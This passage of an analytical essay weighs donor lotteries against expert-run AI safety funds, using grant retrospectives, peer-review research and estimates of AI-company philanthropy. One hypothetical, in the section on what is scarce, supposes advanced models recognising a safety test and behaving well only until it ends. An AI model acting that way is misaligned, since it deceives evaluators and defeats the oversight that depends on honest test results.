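The complaint about lost knowledge is weaker for the winners who wrote about their grants, because they stayed involved. By late 2020 Gleave was a manager of the LTFF, and he later wrote up its grants with Bergal, Habryka and Hubinger in *December 2021*. Rheingans-Yoo modelled his approach on Gleave's report and offered to help future winners. Telleen-Lawton said in 2020 that he would keep looking for projects that needed tens of thousands of dollars, and six years later Habryka listed him as a funder on Lightcone Commons.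 Buonanno helped announce Giving What We Can's last lottery. But people who write publicly about grants are the most likely to stay involved, so the winners who didn't write may have been less active.

Larks replied that a winner's extra research is useful even if nobody else reads it. Telleen-Lawton's account fits this, since he went from spending a couple of hours choosing among familiar names to searching for something new. However, more research does not necessarily lead to better grants, and the critic compares the winner with a fund, not with a donor who chooses alone.

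A duty to publish could also discourage people from entering. A reader of Rheingans-Yoo's first report said some donors had hesitated to enter because they didn't want to write one. The reader pointed out that these donors' entry wouldn't make a report from another winner any less likely. A reader of Gleave's report feared that such a thorough example would push later winners to behave like foundations and avoid good grants that they could justify only by intuition or private information. If that happened, the community would learn more about each grant but lose some of the variety that lotteries are supposed to add.

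Caleb Parikh, who was running EA Funds at the time, also disagreed with AnonymousEAForumAccount, though EA Funds was the critic's preferred alternative. He thought donor lotteries were great, and wrote that they were fairly cheap to run compared with managed funds, took little attention from people who didn't enter, and gave entrants a good sense of their odds and the size of the pot. This answers the critic's further complaint that few people want to enter, because a cheap service can be worthwhile for a small group. His points don't show that the winners choose well. The low cost is also questionable, since Giving What We Can dropped the lottery two months later to free staff and money for other work.

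The winners' accounts show that some of them found projects they would not have looked for with a small sum, and that a $25,000 gift can come at a useful moment. They can't show how the average winner compares with a fund. Nobody knows what the LTFF would have done with the same $25,000 in 2017, and the winners assessed their own grants, sometimes with information from the recipients. Even if the three reports were a random sample and all three winners had done well, a true success rate of only 37% would produce that result about one time in twenty. The sample isn't random, because winners choose whether to publish, and someone who wasted $100,000 has little reason to do so. Still, all three who published described their mistakes openly, and two of them named lost time or slow decisions among the worst.

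### How much better than a fund the grants must be

The critic doubted that 40 hours of research would be enough to beat a fund, or that 500 would be worth the time. Suppose a winner could instead have worked those hours at $100 an hour and given the pay to the fund. Then 40 hours of research cost $4,000 and 500 hours cost $50,000. If her grants do a fraction *g* more good per dollar than the fund's, the extra good is worth *g* times the pot given to the fund, so she breaks even when *g* equals the cost of her time divided by the pot.

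| Pot | Improvement needed after 40 hours | Improvement needed after 500 hours |
|---|---|---|
| $45,650 | 8.8% | 110% |
| $100,000 | 4% | 50% |
| $200,000 | 2% | 25% |
| $500,000 | 0.8% | 10% |
| $2 million | 0.2% | 2.5% |

For a $200,000 pot, the size of the last one, 500 hours of work would be worth a quarter of the money. Telleen-Lawton would have had to more than double the fund's results. With $2 million, the same work would be worthwhile if it improved the grants by only 2.5%. The critic's argument is therefore strong for the $100,000 to $200,000 pots the critic had in mind, but much weaker for the largest ones. If the winner uses the pot to hire a researcher, the grants have to improve by slightly more. After spending $50,000 of a $200,000 pot on research, she has to do a third more good per dollar with the remaining $150,000 to make up for it.

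The actual winners are hard to place in this table because Telleen-Lawton didn't give his hours and Rheingans-Yoo gave them only for a few checks. For his next grants, which he expected to range from $30,000 to $200,000, he planned to spend a few hours on a first look at each proposal and a few tens of hours on a final investigation. If that came to 35 hours, it would cost $3,500, which is less than 2% of a $200,000 grant but nearly 12% of a $30,000 one. On these figures, a winner who splits a pot into many small grants should spend much less time on each.

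A winner who finds no promising projects in 40 hours can still give the pot to a fund, so at $100 an hour she risks only $4,000 of work, or 2% of a $200,000 pot. Suppose a promising project would need another 460 hours of checking and would turn out 40% better than the fund. It would add $80,000 of value for $46,000 of work, a net gain of $34,000. The first 40 hours are therefore worthwhile if she has at least a 12% chance of finding such a project. If she does all 500 hours before giving up, she loses $50,000 of work, so the option of giving to a fund protects her much better if she uses it early.

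The value of the fallback also depends on whether the winner knows when to use it. Suppose half of all winners find projects 30% better than the fund's and half find projects 30% worse. If they all make their own grants, the gains and losses cancel out. If each winner can tell which group she is in 70% of the time, and gives the pot to the fund when she thinks her projects are worse, the average result is 6% better than the fund's. That gain is worth $12,000 on a $200,000 pot, enough to pay for 40 hours of research but not 500, and $120,000 on a $2 million pot, enough for either. If she can only guess which group she is in, the average gain is zero and her research is wasted.

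This is why the critic worries that winners will overrate themselves. A winner who spends 500 hours and then mistakenly chooses projects 30% worse than the fund loses $60,000 of value and $50,000 of time, together more than half of a $200,000 pot. AnonymousEAForumAccount sees no evidence that winners pass their money to funds, but concedes that this may only be because so few have said where it went. Rheingans-Yoo delegated some of his decisions by granting a total of $115,000 to Fast Grants and the Bottleneck Fund, which both chose other projects to support.

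Choosing between funds may be the easiest way for an inexperienced winner to justify her time. If she spends 40 hours comparing funds for her $500,000, and her time is worth $100 an hour, the fund she picks has to be only 0.8% better than the one she would have chosen without the research. Buonanno avoided a fund or evaluator that was probably unreliable. If it would have done even 10% less good with his $500,000 than the alternative, avoiding it was worth $50,000, or 500 hours of his time at the same rate.

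## How well expert grantmakers pick

Giving a pot to an expert-run fund makes sense only if the fund's managers choose well. They have to turn down proposals that would achieve little and recognise which of the others most deserve money. A person can be good at the first task and poor at the second, just as a teacher may easily spot failing essays but struggle to say which of two good ones is better.

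### What became of the LTFF's early grants

Sempere (2021), in *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, followed up at least two years later on the people and projects the LTFF supported in its November 2018 and April 2019 rounds. He searched briefly for each grantee on Google, LessWrong and the EA Forum, asked whether the grant had achieved its purpose or something similarly valuable, and sorted 23 grants into five groups.

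| Outcome | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Not as successful as hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |

Eleven of the 23 grants (48%) met or exceeded expectations, and they account for 41% of the money. Sempere gives a success rate of 30% to 40%, closer to the share of money. If all six grants in the last row also succeeded, the figures rise to 74% of the grants and 76% of the money. Sempere was at first inclined to treat silence as failure, but when he followed up some of the grants, he discovered work that was unpublished or hard to find.

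Sempere published only two of his verdicts in detail. Robert Miles received $39,000 to make videos about AI safety. His videos had been getting about 20,000 views each, and the nine he made in the next two years averaged 107,000. Sempere rated this grant more successful than expected, although he couldn't tell whether the viewers became researchers or donors. Vyacheslav Matyuhin received $50,000 for a community centre in Moscow. By Matyuhin's account, the grant kept the centre open until 2020, when the centre began to pay for itself. Sempere rated this grant as successful as expected, and noted that someone who can't read Russian would find it hard to check.

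Grantees who had already done the kind of work they applied to do seemed to perform significantly better than the others, which suggests that fund managers can learn something from an applicant's record. But the sample included only one grant for building skills, and the LTFF later funded many career changers, who had little relevant record to judge.

Bergal, the fund's departing chair, writes in *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund* that she thinks the fund did a lot of good overall. She names seven grantees that stand out as "great", including Miles, the prediction market site Manifold Markets, and an early version of the MATS training programme. She had no particular reason to think the quality of the grants had declined as replies slowed down. Her list shows that the fund sometimes backed projects that became well known, but she chose the examples herself, helped to run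 the fund, and didn't estimate what the grantees would have done without its money.

### Why success is hard to score

Counting successes gives a useful workshop the same weight as the start of a major research programme. If 2% of a fund's grants are large successes, as in the earlier example, a sample of 23 has a 63% chance of containing none. For a fund with twice that success rate, the chance is still 39%. A retrospective of this size therefore can't distinguish an excellent fund from an ordinary one if most of the value comes from rare successes.

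We also can't tell from the count whether the managers took enough risk. Sempere was disappointed by the success rate of 11 out of 23 but thought it might be about right for a fund looking for a few big wins. One reader thought that so many successes meant the fund was too cautious. Either could be right, depending on how large the successes were.

Sempere also had no comparison group. Miles was earning about $12,000 a year from supporters and might have made some of the same videos without the grant. To measure the managers' judgement, Sempere would have needed to know how the rejected applicants fared. If half of them had done equally well with money from elsewhere, the managers' choices would look much less impressive.

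Evaluators often know the grantees too. Sempere left out five grants worth $195,000, almost a fifth of the money in the two rounds, because he saw a conflict of interest. He also kept most of his verdicts private because a harsh review could hurt someone who had taken a reasonable risk, and a mistaken one could hurt a grantee unfairly. He showed the full version to some of the fund's managers, but other readers can't check those verdicts.

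Even a well-informed judge may be imprecise. In *Austin's Scores*, Austin looks back at a set of small grants. He had expected to compare the value of, for example, a blog post and a software tool, but he mostly judged whether people had delivered what they promised. He found projects easier to compare within forecasting, a field he knew, but could still imagine changing any of his dollar estimates by a factor of two. A retrospective with errors that large could not detect the 2% improvement that would make 40 hours of research worthwhile for the winner of a $200,000 lottery pot.

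Grantmakers can avoid some of these problems by writing down predictions before they make a grant. Open Philanthropy did this and later checked the results. According to a one-line summary in the *Open Philanthropy* entry of a wiki about the blog Astral Codex Ten, its predictions were very well calibrated, but their accuracy was only modestly better than chance. A forecaster is well calibrated if events she calls 40% likely happen 40% of the time. If 40% of grants succeed, she could achieve this by giving every grant a 40% chance, but that wouldn't help her choose between them. To rank proposals well, she has to give higher chances to the ones that succeed than to the ones that fail.

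### Giving What We Can's checks on the funds

In 2023 Giving What We Can's research team examined the LTFF and Longview's Emerging Challenges Fund to decide whether to recommend them. The team asked each fund for information, identified the questions most likely to settle the decision, and investigated until it could justify an answer. This took about ten researcher-days per organisation, including many on planning and correspondence.

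Giving What We Can's *Our 2023 evaluations of evaluators* gives three main reasons for recommending the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF). The fund had strong applicants and a good basic process for choosing among them, it could use a lot more money, and the team knew of no clearly better option for reducing global catastrophic risks. The team also wanted the fund's managers to keep more and better records of their reasoning and to answer applicants faster. It attributed both problems mainly to the large number of applications.

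These reasons are mostly about how the fund worked and don't show how much its grants achieved. The third depends on which alternatives the team had examined, and the team had not yet looked at the Founders Pledge fund in the same area. But the team did not recommend everything it evaluated. In the same round, it declined to rely on a well-known evaluator of animal charities, and Giving What We Can's *Our 2024 evaluations of evaluators* reports that it decided against including a Founders Pledge fund for global health and development.

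Longview had recorded forecasts of what the recipient of one grant, made several years earlier, would achieve. For the report on Longview's fund, Townsend compared these forecasts with public information and found that the recipient had done at least as well as predicted. He already knew this recipient, so he could judge Longview's reasoning better than he could for a more technical grant. But this was one success among the few grants he could examine, and Longview normally checked its old forecasts only when considering a renewal.

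Townsend lists serious limits to the evaluation. Giving What We Can had started the Longview fund and written its public reports, and his team had little expertise in catastrophic risks. Experts in the field often disagreed about whether a grant was good or bad on balance. He saw less to improve in Longview's process than in the LTFF's, but found no clear reason to think that an extra dollar would do more good at one fund than at the other, so Giving What We Can planned to split its own fund's money equally between them.

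Giving What We Can's team could test an evaluator more thoroughly when there were numbers to work with. *GWWC's 2025 evaluations of evaluators* (2025) examined the Happier Lives Institute, which compares charities by their effect on people's wellbeing. The team reran the institute's older model of a malaria charity with assumptions from one of its recent evaluations. The charity then looked about as cost-effective as the ones the institute recommended, though the estimate was very uncertain. This was one reason the team didn't adopt the institute's recommendations. The LTFF's managers scored most applications by judgement, so a similar team would have had few calculations to rerun.

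That 2025 round didn't cover any funds for catastrophic risks. The team still relied on its 2023 evaluations of the LTFF and the Longview fund, and listed new evaluations among its next priorities. By the following autumn, both funds had announced that they were closing.

### What panels of scientists can predict

Governments have used expert panels to fund science for decades, so there are far more grants to study than in existential risk reduction. Researchers can also count publications and citations, which are poor measures of value but easier to track than changes in existential risk. Even so, *What do we know about grant peer review in the health sciences?* (Guthrie, Ghiga and Wooding, 2018) reviewed 105 papers and found remarkably little evidence on how efficiently peer review allocates money.

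*Using lotteries to increase fairness and efficiency in research assessment* (Barnett, 2025) gives Australian figures on how much a proposal's success depends on which reviewers it happens to get. About 9% of proposals always won funding, 29% sometimes did, and 61% never did. Reviewers therefore agreed about most rejections, but for roughly three-quarters of the proposals with any chance of success, the outcome depended partly on luck. The 61% may still include good proposals, because a panel with little money has to refuse some work it likes, and reviewers can share a blind spot.

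Barnett illustrates that danger with Katalin Karikó, who wanted to use messenger RNA as a medicine when the idea seemed outlandish. She once applied to a scheme that had seven applicants and money for six, and hers was the only application rejected. A random draw would have given her a six in seven chance of funding. Messenger RNA later became the basis of vaccines against Covid-19. But Barnett chose this example because of how the story ended, and people rarely remember the many outlandish ideas that panels were right to reject.

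The LTFF's managers also disagreed with each other, though no one seems to have published figures. Bergal says that managers she considered weaker sometimes wanted to reject a grant she thought was really good, or missed a reason why a grant would be bad. Parikh, commenting on her post, says that quite a few grants that seemed borderline to some managers seemed harmful to others, particularly the more experienced ones. If the more experienced managers were right, expertise helps most in noticing dangers that newcomers miss. But they may instead have become more cautious, since nobody checked whose judgement was better.

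Reviewers can agree and still be wrong, so other researchers have compared panels' scores with later results. A 2015 study by Li and Agha, presented in Science in the Classroom's *Does peer review choose the best science?*, tracked the publications, citations and patents that came from about 130,000 grants awarded by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Clancy explains in *What does peer review know?* that proposals with better scores tend to have more impact, but that panels are far from superb forecasters.

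Li and Agha had no results from proposals the NIH rejected. Park, Lee and Kim came closer to comparing funded and rejected proposals by studying ones that the NIH could fund only because of extra money from an economic stimulus programme. Clancy reports that a normally funded proposal had a 7% chance of producing one of the most-cited 5% of papers from the two groups combined, while a stimulus-funded proposal had a 4% chance.

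The panels had therefore favoured the better group, but the grants they would normally have turned down still succeeded more than half as often. With 100 grants in each group, the NIH would expect seven highly cited papers from its first choices and four from the rest. The first group also includes the panels' outstanding favourites, which are easier to pick out, so the comparison doesn't show that the panels could distinguish a proposal just above the funding line from one just below it.

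People can differ greatly in talent even when the differences are too hard to see for a funder to use, as the blog Nintil points out. Its research review, *Fund people, not projects IV*, concludes that panels do much better than chance, especially at predicting the papers with the most impact, but leave a lot unexplained. Sinatra and colleagues' 2016 findings were similarly mixed. A scientist's most-cited paper was equally likely to come at any point in the sequence of their publications, but some scientists were consistently better than others at producing highly cited work, and their early papers were enough to show it.

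This helps a funder choose between two professors more than between two students who have published nothing, and the LTFF's applicants were often more like the students. Its managers also wanted to help prevent catastrophes, which citations don't measure. A paper on making AI systems follow instructions might attract hundreds of citations because companies find it useful, but do little to prevent a catastrophe.

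A grantee's later success can also make a panel look better at picking than it was. Bol and colleagues found in 2018 that early success led to later success among researchers who applied for Dutch grants. If winning a first grant helps a scientist win the next, her career will eventually seem to confirm the first panel's choice, even if that panel chose at random. The same could happen in AI safety when other funders treat an LTFF grant as a recommendation.

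### Drawing lots among good proposals

If panels can't reliably rank the proposals in the middle, a funder might as well choose among them at random. New Zealand's Health Research Council did this for grants of NZ$150,000 over three years. Reviewers answered yes or no on whether the research could be transformative and whether the proposal was exploratory but viable. A proposal entered the draw if most of its reviewers answered yes to both.

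In a survey of applicants, 63% accepted a lottery and 25% opposed it. Support was higher among those who had won money at random. According to Barnett, the researchers wanted the funder to remove ineligible applications and fund the outstanding ones first, so that the draw decided only between proposals of equal merit. That would roughly match the Australian figures, with a small group always funded, a large group never funded, and a draw for the rest.

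The British Academy, which supports the humanities and social sciences, began a larger trial in 2022. Its fellows still assess every application, but a draw decides which of those that pass their quality threshold get money. Around 60% have passed in each round. The Academy's *Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases* (2025) reports that applications rose by about 70%, from some 600 to more than 1,100 in the most recent round.

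The winners also became more ethnically diverse. Researchers of Asian or Asian British heritage received 11% of awards before the change and 17% after it, while their share of applications rose from 13% to 19%. Most of the increase in their share of awards therefore seems to come from the rise in their share of applications. The draw is random, so the gap between 19% of applications and 17% of awards must come from the quality threshold or from chance. Black and Black British researchers' share of awards rose from 2% to 3%.

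None of this shows whether the research is as good. The grants last up to two years, so three years of the trial did not produce enough results to tell, and the British Academy extended it to 2028. In the 2025–26 round, the Academy made 244 awards of up to £10,000 each from more than 1,200 applications. If 60% of applications passed the threshold again, each of those had about a one in three chance in the draw.

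Barnett lists objections to such lotteries, including that they may attract weaker researchers and lead everyone to put in less effort. The steady 60% pass rate is mildly reassuring, because a flood of careless applications should have lowered it unless the fellows relaxed their standards. Less effort could even be an advantage. Barnett cites a fellowship that received 160 applications for a single $25,000 award. If applicants' time is worth $30 an hour, a little over five hours each would be worth as much in total as the award.

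The LTFF wasted much less of its applicants' time. If each of the 878 people who applied in the year to March 2023 had spent ten hours on the form, their time would have been worth about $263,000, or 3% of the $9.1 million the fund granted. Drawing lots would have saved its managers some work on close decisions, but they spent only about three hours on each application.

A draw would also have provided the missing comparison group. Some countries have allocated medical school places by lottery, and researchers used this kind of lottery to show that having a doctor in the family improves health and prolongs life. A fund could do the same with 100 borderline applicants by paying 50 of them at random. If 50% of the funded group and 30% of the others were doing useful safety work three years later, the difference would be just large enough to distinguish from chance. The experiment would show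 what a grant adds for a borderline applicant. To test the managers' judgment of the other applicants, the fund would also have to pay for some projects they wanted to reject, which few donors would like.

### Drawing a project and drawing a decider

The British Academy's trial can't show that a randomly chosen donor would choose well, because it selected projects at random, while a donor lottery selects the person who chooses the projects. The Academy's fellows had also rejected about 40% of the applications before the draw, whereas anyone with money could enter a donor lottery. The closest equivalent to the trial would be a lottery among people who had all passed a test of grantmaking.

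The mathematical models that some scholars have used to argue that funders would do better with more randomness don't help the case for the donor lottery much either. *Policy Considerations for Random Allocation of Research Funds* (Avin 2018) describes the models as fairly abstract, and their results can depend heavily on one assumption. For example, in a 2010 model of company promotions, Pluchino and colleagues found that promoting people at random worked better than promoting the best performers. But they had assumed that an employee's performance in one job doesn't predict her performance in the next. If that were true of grant applicants, the LTFF's managers would have had no reason to consider their past work.

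The evidence on disagreement applies better here. A project in the middle group that any given evaluator would support half the time has a 50% chance of getting money from a single fund. If two lottery winners also consider it independently, the chance that at least one of the three funds it rises to 87.5%. This helps a good idea that the fund's manager would reject, but it also makes a harmful idea more likely to get money, which is the unilateralist's curse again. The chance stays at 50% if the winners ask the fund's managers for advice and follow it.

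How much a donor loses by relying on imperfect experts depends on how much money there is to give away. In a hypothetical set of 100 proposals that cost the same amount, 10 would do 10 units of good each, 40 would do 1 unit each, and 50 would do nothing. The table compares three ways of choosing among them.

| Method | Good done by 30 grants | Good done by 10 grants |
|---|---|---|
| Draw from all 100 proposals | 42 | 14 |
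| Reject the 50 useless ones, then draw | 84 | 28 |
| Rank every proposal correctly | 120 | 100 |

With money for 30 grants, close to the share of applications the LTFF approved in its busiest year, experts who can only recognise useless proposals achieve 70% of what perfect judges would. With money for ten, they achieve 28%. A fund that is short of money therefore depends much more on its managers' ability to rank strong proposals, the skill that research on grant review gives least reason to trust.

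Rejecting weak proposals can also go wrong if the best ideas look weak. If the experts in the example threw out five of the ten excellent proposals along with the 50 useless ones, 30 grants drawn at random from the rest would do 60 units of good instead of 84. That is still better than drawing from all 100, and the experts would have to miss a much larger share of the excellent proposals before screening did worse.

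The Australian and NIH figures support the view that experts have a real advantage in screening proposals, though both come from science funding. A lottery winner can use the experts' screening by asking a fund which proposals passed its bar but are still waiting for money, as many were at the LTFF in 2023. If she picks from that list, she may do about as well as the fund's managers would, because small differences between the managers' scores probably meant little. Funding a project no expert has examined is riskier, and she should have a strong reason to think she knows something the experts don't.

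## What a small gift adds when large funders dominate

A donor's $1,000 may help a good project less than it seems to, because a richer funder might have paid anyway. In AI safety, that funder is often Coefficient Giving. In 2026, it expects to direct about $1 billion to AI work from Good Ventures, Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz's foundation, and additional money from dozens of other donors. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* reports that its total giving across all causes rose by over 50% in 2025, and that donors other than Good Ventures supplied more than $200 million.

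| Funder | Amount | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving, from Good Ventures | About $1 billion | Expected AI grants in 2026 |
| Longview Philanthropy | Over $50 million | All causes in 2025 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $20 million to $40 million | Expected 2026 rounds |
| Lightcone Commons | $15 million to $25 million | Expected first round in 2026 |
| Transformative AI Fund | About $1 million | Seed grant in 2026 |

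The first figure is roughly eight to twelve times the other four combined. Some of the money in the smaller rows goes to other causes. According to the Longterm Wiki, for example, 86% of the $34.33 million in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 round went to AI safety. The table leaves out what AI companies spend on their own safety research.

### How a small gift replaces a large one

Suppose a research group needs $500,000, and a large funder plans to cover whatever other donors don't. Money given to the group does 3 units of good per dollar, while the last project the funder can afford does 1. If a donor gives the group $1,000, the funder pays $499,000 and spends the $1,000 it saved on a project similar to that last one. The donor has added 1,000 units of good instead of the 3,000 she expected. She would have done twice as much good by giving to a project that does 2 units per dollar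 and that the funder would never consider.

In practice she can't be sure what the funder will do. Let *p* be the chance that it would have filled the gap, *v* the good done per dollar by the group, and *m* the good done by the funder's last dollar. Her gift then does

*p*·*m* + (1 − *p*)·*v*

units per dollar on average. With an 80% chance of replacement, that comes to 1.4 in the example. A funder is unlikely to change a grant because of a single gift of $1,000, but it may well notice a hundred of them in the group's accounts.

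When a gift replaces a large funder's money, the good it does depends on *m*, which tends to fall as the funder's budget grows and it funds projects further down its list. In an appeal to new funders, Coefficient Giving says it can typically recommend opportunities that are 2 to 5 times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal AI safety funding. One reason is that other donors can back organisations Good Ventures is not well placed to support. Coefficient Giving has an interest in attracting these donors, and its estimate concerns projects its own staff chose. A donor with $1,000 who guesses at a neglected project can't assume she will do as well.

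Matching can make a small gift draw in a large funder's money instead of replacing it. In 2023, Coefficient Giving added $2 to every $1 that other donors gave the LTFF. If the LTFF's grants did 1.5 units of good per dollar and Coefficient Giving's last dollar did 1, a donor's dollar did 1.5 units directly and added 1 more by moving $2 to a use that was better by 0.5 units per dollar, for a total of 2.5. This only works if Coefficient Giving would otherwise have kept the matching money for something else.

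### What large funders leave out

A small gift is least likely to replace a large funder's money when the project is too small for that funder to evaluate or too new for it to have heard of. A funder may need to answer almost as many questions about a researcher who wants $7,500 to change careers as about an organisation asking for $750,000, so a funder with few staff has good reason to spend its time on the organisation.

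Political work is also hard for institutions to support. Good Ventures is a private foundation, so it can't pay for election campaigns and faces tight limits on lobbying. Anthropic has set aside 5% of its shares for a new Public Benefit Fund, but The New Indian Express' *From Carnegie to Claude* reports that the company won't use them for lobbying or political giving. A person can support a lobbying group from her own bank account, though she usually gives up the tax deduction. A charity that hosts a donor lottery generally can't fund such a group on a winner's behalf. Lightcone Commons, however, can make grants to individuals, companies and 501(c)(4)s, a class of American non-profits that may lobby, according to Parikh's *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*.

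A large funder may pass over a project because it is unusual or because the funder prefers not to be associated with the people behind it. By early 2025 Good Ventures had stopped funding many Republican-leaning think tanks, research on whether AI systems can be sentient, and several organisations linked to the rationalist community around LessWrong. Many think tanks outside the United States were themselves reluctant to take money from an American funder because they didn't want to seem influenced by it.

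A donor who finds such a project should ask why the large funder didn't support it. If the law prevented a grant, she can infer nothing about the project's quality from the lack of one. If experts studied the plan and thought it would fail or do harm, her money would increase the project's budget, but that might be bad. A charity's director can usually tell her which funders the organisation approached, though not always why they refused.

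More money from AI companies might not close these gaps. Sarah Wolfolds, who studies non-profits at Cornell University, told The New Indian Express that organisations tend to adjust their programmes to suit the available money, and that other causes can suffer. A group campaigning to halt advanced AI development could struggle to raise money from people whose wealth is in shares of the companies developing it. This isn't certain, because many of those people are worried about AI themselves.

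### How much money is coming

The best-known estimate of future giving from AI wealth is by Nan Ransohoff, who works on public goods at the payments company Stripe. In *The third wave of American philanthropy* (May 2026), she predicted that this wealth would add about $37 billion to $100 billion a year in intended giving. She based the estimate on three pools of money and calls her method "napkin math".

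| Source | Basis of the estimate | Assets |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | 26% of a company worth $850 billion | $220 billion |
| Anthropic's seven co-founders | 80% of a 13% stake in a company worth $900 billion | $90 billion |
| Anthropic's employees | An earlier estimate of $20 billion to $40 billion, raised because the company's value had grown | $60 billion |

The pools total $370 billion. If their owners want to spend 10% a year, they will be looking for $37 billion worth of projects. For the upper figure, Ransohoff assumes that both companies double in value and that donors aim to spend 15%. That gives $111 billion, which she rounds down to about $100 billion. Americans give about $600 billion a year to charity, so this range would increase giving by 6% to 17%.

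These sums are what donors might want to spend across all the causes they care about. Ransohoff warns that actual spending could be much lower, because companies can do badly and donors may not find projects they like. The 10% rate also looks high for the largest pool. She considers it conservative because foundations typically pay out 5% to 9% a year and donor-advised funds 20% to 25%, but that pool, with almost 60% of the assets, belongs to a foundation. In March the OpenAI Foundation pledged to grant $1 billion over the following year (Beaty 2026, *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1 billion*). That is less than 0.5% of its $220 billion, whereas 10% would be $22 billion.

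Since then, Anthropic's value has risen. WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) reports that the company listed on the stock market in November at a valuation of around $1.5 trillion. Anthropic says about a fifth of its shares will serve public-benefit purposes, counting the founders' pledges, the matching of employees' donations and the new fund. At that valuation, those shares are worth about $300 billion. With OpenAI's foundation still at $220 billion, Ransohoff's 10% would now come to about $52 billion a year.

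A pessimistic estimate based on the same assets is far lower. Nick Allardice, who runs the charity GiveDirectly, has pointed out that very rich people have given away only about 1.2% of their wealth a year. At that rate, the $300 billion from Anthropic would produce $3.6 billion a year. The OpenAI Foundation's $1 billion would bring the total to $4.6 billion, less than a tenth of the optimistic estimate. If 5% of the money went to AI safety, the field would gain about $230 million a year on the pessimistic estimate, a useful addition to Coefficient Giving's AI budget, or $2.6 billion on the optimistic one, more than twice that budget.

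Several people who work in philanthropy lean towards the lower estimates. Hughes-Smith (2026), in *The Third Wave of American Philanthropy?*, would not rely heavily on Ransohoff's numbers, given the record of earlier promises such as the Giving Pledge, but still expects a lot of new money. Geneva Global (2026), in *Surfing the Third Wave of Philanthropy*, recalls similar excitement about that pledge, donor-advised funds and MacKenzie Scott's giving, and expects this wave to be less transformative than people think. In the Spear's article *How the AI mega-IPOs could reshape philanthropy*, the philanthropy adviser Ben Morton Wright said he had seen no hard evidence of billions being committed to big problems.

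Some money has moved, though. Washington Jewish Week's editorial *The Promise of Billions* notes that Anthropic reported about $2.1 billion in expenses for matching donations in the first nine months of 2026. The founders also sold more than 23 million shares in the listing, worth about $1.9 billion at the offer price. But their pledges are revocable and legally unenforceable, and no full timetable exists for when the money will reach charities. The matched donations may be delayed too, since a donor-advised fund has no legal deadline for making grants.

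### Four views of what is scarce

If billions of dollars do arrive, the field may have trouble spending them well, and people disagree about why. Some blame a lack of evaluators. Coefficient Giving's technical AI safety team made grants worth about $40 million in 2024 and over $140 million in 2025, while its headcount roughly tripled. Its staff thought each dollar did about as much good as before, which suggests that in 2024 the team left good projects unfunded because nobody had time to examine them. However, the staff were judging their own grants, and the number of good proposals may have grown over the same period.

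EA Funds' new team thinks organisations are scarcer than people. The field has many courses and fellowships to find and train people, but much less support for starting organisations to employ them. A rough calculation supports this view. If a position costs $200,000 a year, including management and computing, $1 billion would pay for 5,000 people for a year, against McAleese's estimate of about 1,100 in the field in 2025. At 30% a year, the fastest growth Gleave thought most organisations could manage, the field would need almost six years to reach 5,000. New organisations could speed this up, but they take time to build. Ransohoff argues that the 12 to 18 months from May 2026 will largely determine whether enough of them exist in time.

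A commentary in Fortune (2026) disputes that charities can't use the money. It calls this idea an "alarming misapprehension" among people in technology and points to the 1.8 million non-profits already at work in the United States. This is a good answer to someone who wants to spend billions on poverty, since a food bank can buy more food next week, but it is weaker for AI safety because very few of those non-profits know how to test a language model for deceptive behavior.

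Parikh, by contrast, thinks noticing underrated considerations matters more than the hours evaluators spend. Suppose funders are about to spend $50 million on a safety test, and nobody has realised that advanced models can recognise the test and behave well until it is over. Extra evaluators who also missed this would approve the grants faster, but a $20,000 study that exposed the flaw could redirect the whole sum. Parikh offers this view as an experienced grantmaker's judgement and gives no figures, which would be hard to collect because nobody can count the considerations a field has missed.

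The last view, which Coefficient Giving takes in its appeal to new funders, is that the field still needs more money. This can be true alongside the other views because projects lack different things. A well-known technical group with a willing foundation behind it may have enough money but struggle to hire, while a lobbying group that no foundation can support may have ten qualified applicants and no money for their salaries.

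The main shortage can also change quickly. In a hypothetical year, donors want to spend $1.5 billion, evaluators have time to approve $1 billion in grants, and organisations can use $1.2 billion well. Another $100 million from donors would achieve nothing until somebody hired more evaluators. Once evaluators could approve $1.2 billion, hiring more of them would be useless until there were more organisations. Real limits are less rigid, but two people can disagree about the main shortage because they have different years in mind.

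### Giving before the new money arrives

A donor who expects large funders to have far more money soon has a reason to give early. Kaufman (2025), in *Front-Load Giving Because of Anthropic Donors?*, imagines that others will give his favourite charity $1 million this year and $10 million next year. He has $200,000 and could give it all now or half in each year. The second $100,000 would raise the charity's income by about 9% this year but only 1% next year, so he expects it to do more good now. He wishes he had given more to 80,000 Hours before Open Philanthropy began funding it.

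Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* gives a similar reason for speeding up the funder's grants. Organisations need time to hire and plan, so money they receive today is worth more than money in two years. Coefficient Giving adds that it doesn't know how much new funding will appear or when.

A sceptic would reply that small donors should wait to find out, or give to another cause. Kaufman acknowledges that Anthropic could fail or that its employees could prefer other projects. When he wrote in December 2025, forecasters' median date for the listing was June 2027, and people were talking about a valuation of $300 billion. Anthropic listed seven months earlier than that, at five times the valuation. This strengthens his case, but a high share price doesn't itself give charities money for salaries. By the time Anthropic listed, the Nasdaq had fallen by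 more than 11% since early October.

A donor can roughly estimate how likely new money must be for giving early to make sense. Suppose each doubling of a charity's income adds the same amount of good. A dollar is then worth a tenth as much if other donations grow tenfold, and twice as much if they halve. If next year has a 50% chance of tenfold growth, a 25% chance of no change and a 25% chance of a halving, a dollar given then is worth 0.8 of a dollar given now. Waiting would make sense only if it let the donor choose a recipient at least 25% better. If the chances are instead 30%, 40% and 30%, next year's dollar is worth 1.03 of a dollar given now, and the advantage of giving early disappears. A donor who takes the risk of a crash in AI shares seriously can therefore reasonably hold some money back.

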